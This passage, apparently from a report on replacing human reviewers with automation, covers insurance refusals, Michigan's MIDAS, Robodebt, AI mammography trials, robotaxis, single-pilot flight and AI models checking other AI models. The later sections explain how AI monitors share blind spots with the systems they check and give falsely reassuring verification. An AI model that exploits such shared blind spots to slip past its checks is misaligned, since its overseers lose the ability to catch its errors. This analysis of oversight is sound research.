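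|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| All care after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% | – |
| All requests | 7.3% | 7.6% | – |

Refusals for nursing facilities rose ninefold while the overall rate barely moved, so the change was not visible in the published total. During the same period, NaviHealth took over reviewing these requests and UnitedHealthcare was introducing other tools to automate reviews. One tool sorted requests into those it could approve and those that people should check. In tests, it made reviews faster and increased refusals. According to company minutes, refusals increased because the original reviewer had missed evidence against the request. If that is right, the software corrected human errors. The investigators left open whether technology or human discretion caused the broader rise in refusals.

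Later evidence makes it less likely that nH Predict was the main cause of the refusals. UnitedHealth says care coordinators have not used the program for advance approvals since May 2023, yet its refusal rate for nursing facilities was slightly higher in June 2024 than in 2022. naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for intensive rehabilitation hospitals, but UnitedHealth refused 66% of requests for them, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. Cost targets and pressure on staff may matter more than the software.

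Many of the refusals were probably wrong, whether people or software caused them. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility refusals that patients or their doctors appealed, according to government inspectors whom the senators cite. That rate overstates the share of all refusals that were wrong, but if the first reviews had been careful, more than three in a thousand appealed refusals should have been upheld. Patients who did not appeal had to pay, go home early or find other care. Some plaintiffs spent up to $70,000, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

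The lawsuit is narrower than the public argument about it. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but left those based on the insurance contract (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). UnitedHealth had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court has to decide whether they did. If a doctor signed whatever the program suggested, it would be unclear whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise.

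In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to disclose how it developed and oversaw nH Predict, what savings it expected, and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved (*Order*, 2026). The company does not have to disclose the source code, which would probably reveal less about the human check than the performance targets would.

The plaintiffs also want compensation for everyone who paid for reviews by people and allegedly did not get them (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. That is more than four years after the complaint, which is longer than many of these patients can wait.

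### Fraud findings in Michigan

Public agencies had similar problems with much simpler software. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MIDAS in October 2013, at a cost of about $47 million, to replace an old computer system and find more fraud. Around the same time, the agency cut roughly 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, according to press reports. Staff had previously examined suspicious cases and decided whether a claimant had lied, but MIDAS could do both without them.

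One of MIDAS's methods was to spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. MIDAS would calculate that she had earned about $460 every week, including the seven in which she had truthfully reported no income. It then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using when she found work. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

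The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were wrong. Staff took part in other findings, 44% of which were wrong, and they may have started from the same misleading weekly incomes.

About 40,000 people faced false accusations between 2013 and 2015, and some went bankrupt. The penalty money went to the agency, so its finances improved as the errors accumulated. Claimants had little chance to object, since many did not learn of the accusation until the state took their money.

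Legal aid lawyers, a university law clinic and local reporters noticed a pattern in the cases. A federal lawsuit in 2015 and pressure from the US Department of Labor helped end the automatic findings that year. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's highest court ruled that claimants could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million in a settlement. Together, the refunds and settlement nearly equaled the cost of building the system, not counting the state's legal expenses.

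### Robodebt in Australia

Australia made almost the same calculation on a larger scale. Its welfare agency compared the income people had reported with tax records and found about 300,000 mismatches a year, but staff could examine only about 20,000 of them. Because benefits depended on what someone had earned in each fortnight, staff asked the person for an explanation and, if necessary, asked employers for payslips.

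In 2015, officials proposed to automate the process, and the government budgeted for savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years. From 2016, a computer sent people letters asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not, or could not find payslips from years before, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. Staff no longer had to contact employers. At its height, the scheme, known as Robodebt, started about 20,000 cases a week, as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

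The agency saved on labour partly by moving the work to the people it accused, whose time did not appear in its budget. An agency employee may need an hour to request payslips from a firm, while a former student who had three casual jobs five years earlier may need several days and may find that one of the employers no longer exists.

In early figures, about one in five people who received the letters owed nothing once they had explained. This understates the problem, because some of the others could not prove their case. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income could not on its own establish a debt. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million.

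A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It calculated that the scheme, which officials had expected to save billions, cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

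Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled against the method several times. The department did not appeal, so his decisions stayed unpublished and applied only to the cases he had heard. People who won got relief, but the public did not learn of the fault, and the computer kept sending the same letter to everyone else. Two women, helped by a legal aid organisation, finally took the question to the Federal Court, where the government could not settle it as quietly.

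### What the cases share

Organizations usually estimated the savings first, often as a specific figure. Cigna's managers knew how much adding an item to the list would save, and Australia included the expected savings in its budget before the system had sent any letters. Managers rarely had a comparable estimate of how many people the system would wrong. Even a small test would have helped in Michigan and Australia. An official who compared 100 averaged incomes with real payslips would have found the fault within days.

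Most of the people affected by the errors had little power to appeal. They were unemployed, or old and recovering from an injury, and the organisation already had their money or could stop their care at once. Van Terheyden had the knowledge and patience to fight Cigna, but for most others the sum was too small to be worth the effort. Because few people appealed, it looked as if they were satisfied. At Meta, the people at risk from a bad product decision can't appeal because they don't know a review took place.

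Outsiders, mainly reporters, legal aid lawyers and government investigators, exposed the problems. But U.S. Bank had its own test results, Cigna's executives had asked about the law, and Australian officials had legal advice. These insiders knew enough to look further and had financial reasons not to. A firm's audit of its own automation deserves some scepticism for the same reason.

These cases are a poor guide to how often automation fails, because reporters and courts seldom investigate systems that work. The earlier human processes also made mistakes, which few people measured.

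Less human review led to better decisions about free school meals in the United States. Children from poor families qualify for these meals, but their parents used to have to fill in a form about their income, which school staff then assessed. A 2004 law requires school districts to compare their pupils with the list of families who receive food stamps and enrol the matching children without a form. Studies for the US Department of Agriculture have found fewer wrong decisions among these children than among those whose parents applied.

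The computer in this case has the data it needs to determine eligibility, because a family on food stamps qualifies for free meals. A yearly income, by contrast, does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Errors also do less harm here, since they usually give a child a free lunch rather than leave a family with a debt. If the computer misses a child, the parents can still fill in the form, and a staff member will read it.

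## What happened to human checks in medicine, driving and aviation?

In breast screening, driving and aviation, mistakes can be fatal and outcomes are usually recorded, so organisations can test whether removing a person is safe before they do it. Swedish researchers ran a trial with more than 100,000 women before recommending fewer human readings of breast scans. Uber removed one of the two operators from its test cars without a comparable trial. Airlines still can't leave one pilot alone in the cockpit for hours, because nobody has shown that it would be safe enough.

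### Two readers for every mammogram

Most European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. If they disagree, a further review decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Fewer than 1% of scans show cancer, so one reader can easily miss it. The second reading is meant to catch cancers the first reader missed.

Double reading takes a lot of specialist time, and specialists are scarce. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) reports that Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. Ireland's health service is exploring AI partly because of staff shortages, according to *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (The Irish Times, 2026). Hospitals mostly want AI to do readings that they struggle to staff, unlike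 an insurer that wants to employ fewer doctors.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned women to double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with later results on cancers diagnosed between screenings from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

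| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row matters most for safety because it shows cancers that appeared between screenings, which the readers may have missed. The limit, set in advance, was a 20% increase in these cancers. The result was a 12% decrease, with a margin of error from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the AI narrowly met the limit.

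Reading with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, so finding them would have led to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

When the software failed on 342 scans in MASAI, two radiologists read them in the usual way. That was easy because the hospitals still had enough radiologists for double reading, but they might not after ten years of using AI.

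The trial supports removing the second reader from most scans. It doesn't support removing both, as the researchers say in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The trial took place in one country with one AI system and one make of scanner. Nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience. They were told to look at each scan before turning on the AI's marks, but they could see the risk score from the start. A less experienced reader in a busy clinic may look less carefully at a scan with a score of 2, and the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives some reason to worry about that.

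### Scans that nobody reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial of a bolder arrangement, in which no radiologist reads the scans that AI classes as low-risk. The researchers applied both this method and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women. Every woman still had the usual human check, so the researchers could see whether radiologists found cancers in scans that the AI would have cleared.

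*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that the AI method excluded about two thirds of scans from human reading. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also recalled 14.8% more women, which exceeded the trial's limit. A summary from France's Institut national du cancer (2026) attributes the extra recalls to ordinary mammograms, the older type of scan. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both recalls and detection stayed about the same.

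On cost alone, a health service has reason to go even further. Hill and Roadevin simulated the British programme using accuracy figures from another Swedish trial. In their model, a human reading costs about £25 and an AI reading about £6.

| Readers | Saving per woman, compared with two people | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | £31 | 1,506 |
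| AI alone | £160 | 1,535 |
| Two people and AI | –£73 | 1,491 |

Hill and Roadevin rank AI alone as the best value, although it leads to 29 more deaths per 100,000 women than one person working with AI. Keeping the person costs an extra £128 per woman and adds 0.0001 years of healthy life, or about £1.3 million for each healthy year gained. They assume the health service will pay £20,000 for a healthy year. The estimated health effects of AI alone are very uncertain, but even at the bottom of the range, the saving outweighs the loss of health when a healthy year is valued at £20,000.

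Here a public body that counts the patient's harm as its own applies the keep-or-remove rule, and the human check still fails. This is a serious argument for full automation, but no health service has tried AI alone on this scale. The accuracy figures come from a trial in which two radiologists also read every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists in that trial, with a margin of error from 7% fewer to 4% more. The model also leaves out the value of having enough skilled radiologists to take over if the AI fails.

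A human check can also leave the AI's findings unused. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader's decision with an AI's for old scans from 50,000 British women. Pairs of readers settled the disagreements. The results were at least as good as with two human readers, and the number of readings fell by 46%, although disagreements rose by 53%.

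The AI had flagged many cancers that nobody diagnosed until later. Before disagreements were settled, at least one reader in the AI arrangement had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 15% when both readers were people. After they were settled, the figures fell to 9% and 6%. The pairs who settled them had overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. This was partly understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that researchers could check. The pairs also prevented many false alarms, so a health service that stopped having people settle disagreements would find more cancers early but recall far more healthy women.

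### What health services have decided

EDITH, a British trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening, started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and about 30 screening centres are due to take part. The health service will change its process only if reading scans with AI proves as safe and effective as the current method, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*.

The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a trial with 660,000 women in three groups. In the first, two people read each scan, as usual. In the second, AI checks the scan for cancers after one person has read it. In the third, AI determines beforehand whether one or two people should read the scan. Each centre begins with a period in which two people read every scan in addition to the AI, so staff can learn to use the AI and check that it works. The researchers will count cancers that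 appear between screenings and follow the women's records for several years. The government will then receive the results and decide how to act on them.

Other countries have adopted AI at different speeds. Norway has a trial of 150,000 women in which two people read a larger share of scans than in MASAI (BiotechHunter, *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*). The radiologist Christiane Kuhl says in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe?* that Germany's programme does not accept AI in place of a radiologist. Denmark has used AI in routine screening since 2021. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, while readers' workload dropped by a third. These figures compare results before and after AI was introduced, so other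 improvements could explain part of the difference.

Software already does one kind of medical screening without a doctor. Sánchez describes a trial in which software checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, and no specialist re-read the images. It caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of healthy patients, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. Patients the software flags then see an eye doctor, so the human check now comes after the screening.

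### Uber's second operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents but can't make rules, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its response was held back for one second by a delay Uber had added to stop the car from braking at false alarms.

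Uber had removed two other safeguards. The Volvo's emergency brake was off while Uber's system was driving, since the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its brake prevented the collision in 17 of them. Uber also put two operators in each car until late 2017. The company said the second operator was there to record data, not for safety. It then gave that work to the driver, who had to watch the road and label events on a screen.

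Vasquez looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. It is harder to look at a phone with a colleague in the next seat, though a second operator might not have seen Herzberg either. Vasquez had driven the same loop dozens of times, nearly always without incident, so Uber also faced the hidden-effort problem.

In its 2019 report, the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to assess the risks properly and doing too little about operators' complacency. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Watching a few minutes of video from each operator every week would have taken little effort and would probably have revealed the phone. The board also criticised Arizona, which had attracted test cars with light rules and did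 little to oversee them. Uber went back to using two operators per car and began to monitor them in real time. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Many cars have since begun driving without a safety driver, and much better evidence supports the change. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, usually starts in a new city with a specialist behind the wheel. It then sends the cars out without one, carrying employees first and the public later. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles with no driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

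Waymo has an interest in the result, but companies must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check its crash count. Comparing that count with human drivers' is harder because people often don't report minor crashes. Counts of serious injuries are more reliable because police nearly always record them. Flaws in the comparison can't easily explain a gap this large.

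There is not yet enough data to tell whether driverless cars prevent deaths. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate one would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have a lower death rate, a company would need them to drive about 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate).

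A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. By late 2025, schools in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 times when Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus. None of those cars had hit a child, so the fault did not show up in the injury figures. Waymo recalled its software to fix it.

Tesla removed its staff from some cars with far less public evidence. It launched robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and began running some cars without one in January 2026. By then it had reported about 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 miles. Most were minor. Tesla withheld the descriptions, so it was hard to tell which ones its cars had caused. Even a perfect record over that distance would have been almost no evidence about the risk of serious injuries.

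People still help Waymo's cars remotely. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. When a car needs help, it sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and an assistant answers but doesn't steer. One assistant can serve 43 cars because few need help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but many asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many asked at once that a queue formed, and the waiting cars blocked traffic. The queueing formula assumes that requests arrive at random, which is a poor description of an emergency. A firm that sets its number of remote staff by demand on an ordinary day will have too few when one happens.

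Stopping is usually a safe fallback for a car, but not always. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California requires separate permits for tests with a driver, tests without one, and public service. Its regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the next year. Arizona had no comparable permit to withhold from Uber before the crash in Tempe.

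### One pilot in the cockpit

Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a long flight, so airlines and manufacturers have asked why two pilots need to monitor it. Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that two can be at the controls while the others rest. Under a plan called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would stay in the cockpit during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be there for take-off and landing. A flight that now needs three pilots could then operate with two. Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider the plan. Supporters also cite pilot shortages and argue that a pilot who has slept properly will be more alert for the landing.

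Advocates of replacing human overseers have a good precedent in aviation. Airliners once carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and fuel. When manufacturers designed cockpits that did this automatically, American pilots' unions argued that safety still required a third crew member. A presidential task force found in 1981 that two pilots were enough, and accident rates continued to fall.

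The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published its conclusions in 2025. The study did not find sufficient proof that, with today's cockpits, having one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two. The reasons mostly concerned the pilots themselves. A lone pilot can fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, has nobody to catch a mistake, and at some point needs to use the toilet. The resting pilot, if woken for an emergency, may be groggy for many minutes. EASA set aside its plans for rules on reduced crews and turned to research on cockpits that could detect a pilot's problems and help two-person crews.

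A rule of thumb used by aviation doctors shows how much work the second pilot does. A pilot with a 1% chance of sudden incapacity in a year has about a one-in-a-million chance in any hour. Roughly a tenth of flying time is critical, and the other pilot fails to take over in perhaps one case in 100. The chance of a fatal accident is therefore

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion per hour

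Without a second pilot, the last factor disappears and the risk is 100 times as high, unless a machine takes over successfully 99 times out of 100. A lone pilot could still be acceptable during the cruise, when the autopilot can hold the plane steady and the other pilot is a few metres away, but not for landing until such a machine exists. Garmin already sells a system for small planes that lands the aircraft if the pilot can't, but an airliner would need one that regulators trust to land at any suitable airport and in bad weather.

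In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The plane flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with no pilot in control, until the captain got back into the cockpit and diverted to Madrid. Both supporters and opponents of reduced crews can cite the incident, because the autopilot kept the plane stable but it took another pilot to land it.

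Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the American Air Line Pilots Association, want two pilots at the controls throughout the flight. They argue that pilots constantly correct each other's small errors, most of which never appear in accident statistics. The regulator's own study supports their main points, even though the unions also want to protect jobs and were wrong about the flight engineer.

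Sweden could run a trial while EASA relied on analysis partly because cancers are far more common in screening than fatal accidents are in flying. Cancers turn up in about five scans per 1,000, so a trial of 100,000 women is large enough. Airliners have roughly one fatal accident per five million flights. Showing directly that a reduced crew is no worse would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident, and no regulator could allow that experiment. The manufacturer therefore has to prove in advance, from simulators, known failure rates and the design of the plane, that the machine can do what the second pilot does.

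### Does moderation or compliance have anything similar?

| | Who records the misses? | What came before removal? | Who can say no? | What if the machine fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Hospitals and cancer registries | Randomised trials | The health service | Radiologists read the scans |
| Robotaxis | Police and companies | Miles with a safety driver | State regulators, in some states | The car stops or asks for help |
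| Airliners | Independent investigators | No removal yet | EASA and other regulators | The other pilot takes over |
| Content moderation | Mostly the platform | The platform's own tests | Nobody in advance | Posts can wait or go back up |
| Money-laundering alerts | Often nobody | The bank's own tests | Bank regulators, usually afterwards | Alerts can wait for an analyst |

Moderation and compliance have the best fallback, because people can often review a case later or reverse a decision. A bank can leave an alert open overnight, and a platform can restore a post, but an aircraft in flight can't wait for a pilot. This fallback works only if the firm still employs people who can review the cases.

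The biggest gap between cancer screening and money-laundering checks is in the record of misses. A Swedish woman whose cancer was overlooked will usually see a doctor within a few years, and the cancer registry lets researchers link her diagnosis to the earlier scan. No similar record links a successful money launderer to the alert that software closed. With payment card fraud, customers complain about charges they did not make, so the bank learns of most misses within weeks. This is probably one reason banks could let software approve card payments long before they trusted it with money-laundering alerts.

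Banks could build part of the missing record by sending a random sample of the alerts that AI closes to experienced analysts, without telling them which ones the AI had closed. The banks could then follow those customers for several years to see whether the police or another bank raised concerns. Platforms could do better, since a post stays available for others to judge. If Meta randomly assigned posts to AI or to its human reviewers, an independent test of its moderation would resemble MASAI but would produce results in weeks instead of years.

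Insurers could run the cheapest of these tests, because wrongful refusals are probably far more common than cancers on mammograms and the sample can be much smaller. If about 10% of refusals are wrong, 1,000 randomly chosen files are enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. At $12.50 for a five-minute review, as in the Cigna example, an independent doctor could read them all for $12,500. But unlike the Swedish researchers, who wanted to know how many cancers they had missed, an insurer has little reason to count its wrongful refusals unless a regulator requires it to.

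## Can a second AI do the human reviewer's job?

A firm that drops its human reviewers can have a second AI check the first AI's decisions and pass only doubtful cases to people. This costs little more than having no check, and it makes the remaining human work easier to do well. Suppose the first AI errs on 1% of a million cases, and the checker flags half of those errors and 2% of the correct decisions. People then see about 25,000 cases, and one in five contains a real error, so a reviewer who approves everything unread will soon stand out. But people never see the errors that both AIs miss.

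### Two AIs with the same blind spot

Correlated errors are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases. If an AI errs on 1% of cases and a second AI misses 10% of those errors, whatever their cause, 0.1% of cases still contain an error after the check. But if the second AI shares the first one's blind spot on half of the errors, it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, which leaves 0.5% + 0.05% = 0.55%. A person who misses 40% of errors, independently of the first AI, leaves 0.4%. The person leaves fewer errors even though the second AI is far more accurate on errors outside the shared blind spot. The second AI would leave fewer than the person only if it shared less than a third of the first AI's errors.

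The next table applies these rates to a million cases. The AI check costs 2 cents a case, about the price in Zefr's test. Human review costs $3 a case, including the cost of delay, as in earlier examples.

| Check | Errors left | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | – |
| AI with independent errors | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| AI that shares half the errors | 5,500 | $20,000 |
| Person | 4,000 | $3 million |
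| AI that shares half the errors, then a person | 2,200 | $3.02 million |

Even the checker with the blind spot is good value, at about $4 for each error it prevents. Replacing the person with it lets 1,500 more errors through but saves the firm almost $2,000 for each one. In the earlier example, an error cost the firm and everyone else $1,000 in total, so on these numbers the replacement is worthwhile even when harm to outsiders is counted.

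Keeping both the AI check and the human reviewer is better still for society. A person who reviews every case after the AI check catches another 3,300 errors at about $909 each. But the firm loses only $300 per error, so it will drop the person. The benefit to society also depends on the reviewer being attentive. If the person catches only 30% of the errors, each catch costs $1,800, and the human check is no longer worth the cost even for society.

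### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

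A vote among many models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel contains. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, then

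effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × r)

Nine AI judges from seven model families decided how two sentences relate to each other. The correlation between the judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. Panels of people had the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. When all nine AI judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors were matters of opinion. But the AI judges were not much more independent on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

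A firm might hope to avoid shared errors by buying the checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this can disappoint. If two models wrongly accept a share e₁ and e₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims will get past both. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, which raises that share to 4.2%. The correlation between different families was 0.26, which gives 3.3%. Using a more accurate checker from the same family, which accepts only 5% of false claims, lowers the share further, to 2.9%, if the correlation stays at 0.36.

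In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families made almost no difference to how often both accepted a false claim. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. Another method of reading the models' judgements showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The models judged fixed claims rather than each other's work, where they may share even more errors.

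A small experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) was more encouraging. AI models reviewed 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted mistakes. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the mistakes. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from its being different from the model that wrote the material.

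### Reviewers who agree with each other

Scientific conferences are a good place to compare AI and human reviewers, because several reviewers normally assess the same paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. A detection tool had labelled 21% of them as written by AI. The reviews it labelled resembled one another more than the rest did.

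The difference was larger when Baumann and colleagues generated their own AI reviews of 60 papers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for AI reviewers and 0.81 for people. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with people's scores. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

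Agreement among AI reviewers is a problem when they all overlook the same flaw, because the author and the committee then have no sign that anything is wrong. It is not a fault in itself, since two perfect reviewers would always agree. Human reviewers also disagree partly by chance, and an experiment at another conference in 2021 found that whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on who reviewed it.

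AI reviews can still catch things that people miss. AAAI, another large AI conference, provided AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors, but also found them more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor points. These results are a good reason to add an AI reviewer to a human panel, but only weak support for replacing the human reviewers.

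### How an AI check creates false confidence

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI verification can be dangerous because it looks cheap. In an extension of their model, a firm uses whichever checker costs less, a person or an AI. The AI gets cheaper as computing power grows, so more and more work counts as verified. If the checker shares the first AI's blind spots, the work drifts further from what people want while the share counted as verified looks reassuring. They represent this effect with a multiplier, which they assume is much larger than 1. The studies of correlated errors support the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate the multiplier.

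The false confidence can also lead a firm to drop a human check that is worth keeping. Suppose the firm tests its checker on known mistakes, most of which were easy to notice. The checker catches 90% of them, so the firm concludes that only 0.1% of cases still contain an error. It then calculates that a person who reviews every case would catch 600 errors for $3 million, or $5,000 each. The true figure is 0.55%, which brings the cost down to $909 per error caught. Even a regulator who cared about everyone's losses would make the wrong decision using the firm's estimate.

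A firm can estimate how many errors get past both AIs by having people re-check a random sample of the cases that both approved. In a sample of 5,000, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find about three if the true error rate were 0.1%, and 16 or 17 if it were 0.55%. At $3 a case, the re-check would cost $15,000.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a cheaper test that requires no human judgement. The firm asks both models about two statements that can't both be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The test detects only errors that make models contradict themselves, and misses cases where both models consistently have the answer backwards, so finding no contradictions is weak evidence that the models don't share errors.

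### Proofs that a computer can check

Some automatic checkers don't share an AI's blind spots because they don't learn from examples. An AI can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules. The program rejects a wrong proof, however fluent it is. Apart from rare bugs in the program, the result is reliable however the AI found the proof, even if nobody can follow it. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification", where checking an answer takes far less work than understanding how the AI produced it.

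The method works for some software too. A programmer can require that a sorting program always return its items in ascending order, and an AI can try to prove that it does. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The computer guarantees that the program meets the stated requirement, but a person still has to make sure the requirement is right.

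Most reviewers work on questions that nobody can state this precisely. A proof could show that an insurer's software never pays more than the policy limit, but not that a patient spent five nights in hospital or that a joke between two classmates is bullying.

### Who approves a coding agent's actions?

Software developers have moved quickly from human to AI approval. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write programs and run commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user each time before running a command or changing a file. Most of these actions are harmless, but a wrong command can delete a colleague's work or publish confidential data.

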